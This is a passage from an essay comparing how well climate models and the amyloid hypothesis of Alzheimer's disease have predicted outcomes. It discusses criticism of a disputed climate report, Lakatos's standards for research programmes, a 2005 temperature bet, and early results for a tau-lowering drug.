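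Both criticisms had some basis, and climate scientists had already published versions of them. But the IPCC had adjusted its 2021 projections for the hot models and gives separate projections for lower emissions, so neither criticism shows that its central estimates are too high. Hausfather complained that the five had taken one supplementary figure from the 2020 study, showing that some old projections assumed too much carbon dioxide, and had ignored the study's main finding that the models did well.

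More than 85 scientists answered with a 450-page review. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist in Texas who helped lead it, says they found selective quotation, omission of contrary results and simple errors. In *The Fix is Still In* (2026), Dessler reports hearing from one of the five that a revised version exists. He argues that the revision will deserve attention only if it answers the criticisms one by one, as a scientific journal would require. That demand is reasonable, but Dessler also calls the original report fossil-fuel propaganda, which is unlikely to encourage a reply.

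Florida officials have cited the report to question the "so-called climate crisis" while trying to cut local spending, according to *Florida DOGE embraces Trump's disputed climate report* (Aton and Waldman, 2026).

### How the two records compare

Alzheimer's researchers now fix their predictions more strictly than climate scientists do. A drug company must register a trial's main outcome before anyone sees the results, whereas Hausfather and colleagues chose their method of comparison after the temperatures were known. But the trial rules apply to the drug, not to the hypothesis behind it. Nobody said in 2000 how small a benefit would count against the amyloid hypothesis, so critics and defenders can both cite lecanemab's 0.45-point benefit as support. A climate projection gives a number for the temperature, which anyone can check later.

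The errors also follow different patterns. Of the old climate projections that missed, four were too warm and three too cool, as we would expect if modellers were making scattered mistakes about emissions. The newer models tend to project too much warming, and so do the projections for the tropical atmosphere, so modellers probably share some mistaken assumption in these cases. In Alzheimer's research, almost all the unexpected results have been disappointing. No anti-amyloid drug has helped patients much more than its developers hoped, which suggests that they overestimated how much amyloid matters once symptoms have begun.

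Researchers in both fields have independently tested some of their explanations for failed predictions, using brain scans for Alzheimer's disease and separate temperature records for climate. By Lakatos's standards, the amyloid programme was degenerating for most of the 2010s, when each new drug failed and researchers explained why afterwards. It recovered somewhat when their explanations about dose and target led them to antibodies that clear plaque and slow cognitive decline. Climate modelling has been progressive on global temperature for much longer, but modellers have mostly responded to errors on clouds and the tropical Pacific by adjusting their models afterwards.

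Forecasts that compete with those of climate models have done badly. In 2005 the British climate scientist James Annan bet $10,000 against two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, who expected a less active Sun to cool the Earth. They agreed to compare the average temperature of 1998–2003 with that of 2012–2017. The Sun did become less active, but the later period was clearly warmer, and Annan won.

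The most promising alternative to removing amyloid is lowering tau. In November 2026 researchers presented interim results for diranersen, a drug that reduces the production of tau. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that people given the 60-milligram dose declined 38 per cent less over 96 weeks than those who started on placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on CDR-SB, larger than in the lecanemab or donanemab trials. But this trial was smaller and at an earlier stage, and *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs* (Bell, 2026) reports that nobody knows why higher doses did no better. A real effect usually grows with the dose, at least up to a point, and the best of several doses may look good partly by luck.

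Even if larger trials confirm the result, it will not refute the amyloid hypothesis, in which amyloid starts the process and tau then damages the brain. A drug that blocks a later step should work whether or not amyloid comes first. A true rival hypothesis would have to predict that clearing plaques before symptoms begin makes no difference, which the two prevention trials will also test.
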